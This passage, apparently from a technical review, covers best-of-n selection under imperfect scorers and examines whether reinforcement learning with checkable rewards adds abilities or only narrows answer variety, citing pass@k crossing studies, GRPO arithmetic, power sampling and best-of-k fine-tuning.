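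Win rate gives less weight than average reward to rare disasters and rare triumphs. An answer slightly worse than the base model's counts as the same loss as one that is catastrophically wrong. Sriraman and Block show that a small ε gives no guarantee about the average true reward, so a developer who cares about how bad the worst answers are cannot rely on the win-rate result. If answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and both papers find that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal.

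The scorer must also be highly accurate. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, so a scorer that misorders 0.1% of random pairs misorders at most 6.4% of comparisons between a best-of-64 answer and a base-model answer. If it misorders 10% of random pairs, this upper bound reaches 100% at n = 10 and guarantees nothing. The optimality theorem still holds, but it then means only that no other method has a better guarantee.

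Sriraman and Block's remedy for overoptimisation is to draw N answers, keep the top 1/M by score, and return one of those at random. With N = 1,024 and M = 64, the program picks from the top 16. Drawing more samples then locates the top 1/M more accurately without making the selection stricter, so the guarantee no longer gets worse as N grows. They prove that the chi-squared method can do worse than this one on win rate by an arbitrarily large factor. They also expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the dominant method, since the developer still has to choose M. In the example with overrated answers, this method with M = 64 would return one of them almost every time.

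The remedy limits how common a rare behaviour can become, but that limit can be high. If the scorer always prefers praise and 1% of samples contain it, choosing from the top 1/64 of N samples shows praise to about 64% of users once N is large, compared with 47% under best-of-64. Raising N further keeps it at about 64%, whereas best-of-1,024 would show praise to almost everyone.

Hsu and colleagues argue that how cautiously to select answers should depend on the prompt. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and estimate how the base model's answers are distributed near the top. When high scores are rare, they favour strong selection, as in best-of-n. When many answers score close to the maximum, they favour the cautious linear weighting, because small errors in the scores can then decide which answer is chosen. They report that a method that adapts to each prompt did better than fixed rules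 on maths, multiple-choice and human-preference tests.

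## Maths and code: repeated sampling against models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can more than double the share of maths problems that a language model solves on its first attempt, while slightly lowering the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Some researchers conclude that the training mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already give occasionally. Others think it also teaches new skills, but makes the model's answers less varied, which hides those skills when the number of attempts is large. Experiments from 2026 give some support to both views.

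### A checker in place of a reward model

In maths and programming, a program that checks answers or runs tests can replace the reward model. If the program makes no mistakes, the success rate of best-of-k sampling equals pass@k, as Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*.

A learned scorer can fall far short of this limit. Chow and colleagues drew 32 answers from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. At least one answer was correct on 60.0% of the problems, but a learned scorer picked a correct answer on only 26.8%. A maths checker usually needs the solution in advance, so developers can use it for training and testing but not on a user's new problem.

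Researchers estimate pass@k from one pool of answers, as in the WebGPT experiment. If c of the n answers in the pool are correct, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The fraction is the share of possible batches of k answers that contain no correct one.

### Where base models overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The maths tests used Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Other tests covered models trained for coding and for maths problems with images. The trained models did better with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the largest base model led its trained version by about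 nine percentage points at k = 128.

In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows the results for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same problem.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | New problems of the same kind: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
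|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On new problems of the same kind, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Stopping early would have kept 15 of the 18 points gained in pass@1 and lost less than one point in pass@256.

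The MATH500 results are an exception to the general finding. After 150 steps the trained model was still ahead at k = 256, and so were the models that Yue and colleagues trained with five other algorithms. The curves may cross at a larger k, but these data don't show it.

When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty, pass@1 was about the same as without it, but pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising because one might expect the penalty to preserve the base model's variety.

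### Did the base model already have the answers?

Yue and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly raises the rate of correct answers that the base model already gives. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, one base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those 20.

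Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model solved 25 such problems and produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

Yue and colleagues also measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log probability per token. It was low for answers to two AIME problems, which they take as a sign that the base model could easily have produced those answers. But perplexity, like KL per token, is an average, so a single unlikely but decisive token may barely change it. One token with a probability of one in a million would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 1.4%, even though the base model would almost never produce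 that answer. The problems that both models solved are therefore better evidence than the perplexity.

Critics point out that a loss of variety could produce the same crossing even if training had taught the model something new. Suppose a trained model learns to solve 10 problems that were beyond the base model, but stops solving 15 that the base model solved once in 100 attempts. At large k, it then solves five fewer problems than the base model. Yue and colleagues tested the effect of variety by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. This doesn't rule out a loss of variety, because a higher temperature adds randomness at every token and may not bring back a particular approach that training has made very unlikely.

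Long tasks raise a different objection. Suppose a task takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability 0.5^20, or about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the task 12% of the time. Best-of-64 sampling with a perfect checker would then succeed 99.98% of the time, compared with 0.006% for the base model.

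In a sense the base model already had this ability, since it could do every step, but getting it to finish the whole task would have taken an impractical number of samples. The example assumes that training improves every step of the task, which the experiments by Yue and colleagues neither confirm nor rule out. The researchers suggest that training over many rounds of interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

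### Why average rates mislead

As the MATH results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed, estimating pass@k from an average success rate gives too high a figure when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the checker is perfect. If every prompt has a 1% success rate, best-of-64 succeeds on 47% of them. If half the prompts have a 2% rate and the rest have a rate of zero, the average is still 1%, but best-of-64 succeeds on only 36%, because extra samples solve most of the first half and none of the second.

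Before Yue and colleagues trained it, the base model succeeded in 9.9% of single attempts at the training problems, but it failed to solve about a third of them after 256 attempts each.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on which prompts it improves. Starting from the population with rates of 2% and zero, a developer could double the average to 2% in either of these ways:

| Change to the per-sample rates | Average rate | Best-of-64 with a perfect checker |
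|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 36% |
| Raise the 2% prompts to 4% | 2% | 46% |
| Raise the zero prompts to 2% | 2% | 73% |

A tester who looked only at single answers would see the same improvement in both cases. This arithmetic also applies to an unwanted behaviour that the scorer always prefers. Fine-tuning that spreads the behaviour to new prompts has a much larger effect after selection than fine-tuning that strengthens it where it already occurs.

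### The crossings re-tested

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, asks whether the published crossings could be due to chance. Estimates at neighbouring values of k use the same answers, so an error at one value tends to recur at the next, and separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires evidence that the trained model leads at some small k and trails at some larger one, accounting for all the values of k examined.

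Yang applied the test to nine public models under the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one model passed, narrowly, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine. The curves for these four all cross visibly, between k = 25 and k = 74, but for three of them the later loss could be chance. The crossings may still be real, because 1,000 problems are often too few to detect a small loss. For one of the other models, Yang estimates that the test for a loss would detect a real one only about 21% of the time.

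The token limit can also create or hide a crossing. Base models often write longer answers, and graders count unfinished answers as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model left 31% of its answers unfinished, compared with 12% for its trained version, DeepScaleR. No crossing appeared at that limit, but a statistically supported one appeared at 32,000 tokens, when the base model could finish most of its answers.

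Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit and 128 answers per problem.

| Trained model | Lead over base model at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | 11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason, 7 billion | 5.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 3.7 points | −0.1 points |

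The crossings are statistically supported only for the two smaller models. ProRL's developers had argued that longer training on varied tasks expands the range of problems a model can solve, but on this benchmark the ProRL model fell behind its base model at large k. The comparison included only four models, so the difference between sizes may come from their training recipes.

### Problems gained and problems lost

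The small net losses are larger losses partly offset by gains. DeepScaleR never solved 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once. Its net loss was about 21 problems, so it must have solved about 12 that the base model had not. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem will fail all 128 attempts more than half the time.

Training sometimes had opposite effects on problems that the base model solved equally often. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Training raised the average success rate over the pair from 11% to 41%, but pass@128 on the second problem fell from 100% to zero.

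When Yang removed the problems that the base model solved but the trained model never did, the crossings disappeared. At k = 128 this had to happen, because the base model can't lead once every problem that only it solved is gone. Yang's inspection of the answers is more informative. On the removed problems, training had apparently made one mistake very likely. Over 99% of the trained models' answers ended normally, and 51–58% of them gave the same wrong result, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the models still solved occasionally.

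For nine such problems, Yang gave ProRL the start of a correct solution written by the base model. ProRL never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens, and reached it only 17% of the time when given 4,096, which was often nearly the whole solution. In one case it worked out the step it needed, expressed doubt about it, and went back to the usual wrong answer.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports better evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. A non-trivial share of the problems that the base model failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training, both on maths problems like those in the training set and on a separate benchmark. As training went on, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, since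 a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues instead that without outside exploration, reinforcement learning mainly reweights answers the model already samples, while distillation and search can expand coverage by supplying different ones. Yue and colleagues had found that a model distilled from DeepSeek R1, or trained on R1's written solutions, outperformed its base model at every k they tested.

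Yang found a similar result in a controlled comparison. Yang trained five versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, four with GRPO and one by supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions, then tested them on 3,000 new problems. At k = 1, the main GRPO version led the base model by 23 points, and the fine-tuned version led it by 12. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around k = 200. At k = 4,096 they were still behind by 10 to 17 problems, while the fine-tuned version was ahead by 24. Only one of the four GRPO versions met Yang's full standard for a crossing, so the evidence that the GRPO versions fell behind is weaker than the evidence that the fine-tuned version was ahead.

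*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theorem to reconcile the conflicting results. The curves must cross if training lowers the success rate on the hardest problems and the base model has a fine spread of small but positive rates there. Otherwise they don't cross. At large k, both models have solved every easy problem, so which model is ahead depends only on the problems with very low success rates. A model that gains on those problems can stay ahead at every k.

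### Why small early gains matter in training

In GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training uses each attempt's advantage:

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one attempt in 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26, so the update makes the correct answer more likely. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and the algorithm learns nothing from the group.

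By the same formula as for best-of-16, 15% of groups contain at least one success when the success rate is 1%, and 28% do when it is 2%. Light fine-tuning that raises the rate from 1% to 2% therefore nearly doubles the number of groups the model can learn from.

The effect on the speed of learning is larger still. In a simple model of GRPO where each update changes only the log-odds of success on one kind of problem, the average update is 1.9 times as large at a success rate of 2% as at 1%. A given change in the log-odds also adds about twice as many percentage points at 2%, so the success rate climbs nearly four times as fast. In this model, a developer who starts at 2% instead of 1% saves about two-fifths of the training needed to get from 1% to 50%.

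Real training is more complicated because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Reinforcing correct answers to one problem can raise the success rate on similar ones, sometimes enough for the model to solve problems it had never answered correctly. It can also lower the success rate on others. Yang suggests that when a group contains no correct answer, GRPO can make the base model's most plausible wrong answer more likely. In Yang's experiment, GRPO reduced the average number of different final answers per problem from 18 to about 4.

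This feedback may help explain how a few gradient steps can change results so much. Yang's GRPO versions made their gains in only 100 updates. But some fast gains have a simpler cause. On another set of 1,000 problems, a small Qwen2.5 base model ran past the 8,000-token limit on 78% of its answers. A version trained by reinforcement learning did so on 3%, and solved 42 percentage points more problems at the first attempt. Much of that gain may have come from learning to finish an answer.

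A more speculative explanation is that reinforcement learning can change results faster than training on text because its reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. The reward carries at most one bit per attempt, while training on text gives the model a signal at every token, but most of those tokens have little to do with correctness. On this view, reinforcement learning works quickly only when the base model is already close to the desired behaviour, and earlier training has to bring it there.

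The arithmetic is compatible with this view. The outcome of an attempt with a 1% chance of success carries 0.08 bits of information on average, and one with a 2% chance carries 0.14. The required change in the policy is also small, since raising the success rate from 1% to 50% takes a KL divergence of at least 1.6 nats, or 2.3 bits. But these figures don't show that an update will use the information efficiently, and the explanation is still an informal argument that no controlled experiment supports.

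### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If reinforcement learning mainly concentrates probability on answers that the base model already favours, a sampling method might achieve much the same result without training. Karan and Du (2025) test this idea in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each answer with probability proportional to

(base-model probability)^α,

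with α = 4. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method needs no reward model or checker.

Lowering the sampling temperature also favours likely text, but it sharpens each token's probabilities separately, whereas power sampling sharpens the probabilities of complete answers. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 40%, and another leads to three answers with probability 20% each. With α = 2, power sampling gives the first opening a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it chooses the first 57% of the time. Low-temperature sampling squares the openings' total probabilities, 40% and 60%, and chooses the first only 31% of the time.

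Calculating the exact probabilities would require summing over every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it repeatedly picks a random earlier position and rewrites the text from there. It accepts or rejects each rewrite by a rule based on how probable the old and new versions are. With ten rewrites per block, the method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

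The table shows the accuracy of one answer per question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Karan and Du's GRPO version had trained on MATH problems only.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling comes close to GRPO in maths and science and does better in coding, which the GRPO model was not trained on. Lowering the temperature alone gives most of the gain over the base model, including 19 of the 25 points on MATH500.

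Karan and Du report their largest lead over GRPO with a different model, Phi-3.5-mini. Power sampling solved 73.2% of the HumanEval problems and the GRPO version solved 13.4%. This lead is less impressive than it looks because GRPO training had lowered the model's score from 21.3%.

On MATH500, power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. Its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above one and matched the base model's at large k. Each method had the same number of answers in these comparisons, but an answer from power sampling takes almost nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. With a checker, a developer could use those tokens to draw about nine ordinary answers and keep a correct one.

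These results support the view that the base model already had much of the ability that GRPO brought out on these benchmarks. They provide less evidence about tasks where the base model is very unlikely to produce the correct answer, because sharpening would make that answer even rarer.

### Training for the best of k answers

A developer who plans to draw several answers can use inference-aware fine-tuning, the method mentioned earlier. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises p, the success rate of a single answer. Training for pass@k instead raises 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the effect of each problem on the update is in proportion to the slope of that formula,

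k(1 − p)^(k−1).

For k = 32, this factor is 23 for a problem with a 1% success rate, 1.2 for one at 10% and practically zero for one at 50%. Problems that 32 attempts would solve anyway therefore have almost no effect on training. The model still can't learn from a problem on which no attempt ever succeeds.

Chow and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for the best of several answers, which raised its pass@32 on MATH from 60.0% to 67.0%. On HumanEval, this kind of training raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

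When a learned scorer will choose the answer, training has to account for that scorer's errors. Chow and colleagues trained Gemma on the answers that their scorer selected, rewarding the model when those answers were correct. Best-of-32 accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, and single-answer accuracy rose from 22% to 26%. Pass@32 hardly changed, so the model could solve few additional problems, and the gain came from answers that the scorer could judge better. Versions trained with a perfect checker improved less when the learned scorer chose the answer.

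For code, *The Best of N Worlds* extends the method to partial credit, such as the share of tests that a program passes. Its objective replaces each answer's reward with a value based on the best reward in every group of k answers that includes that answer. Ordinary GRPO had raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's score on a set of contest problems from 21.1% to 25.7% at k = 1 but lowered it from 54.1% to 51.6% at k = 128. The new objective raised the expected best score among k answers by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods.
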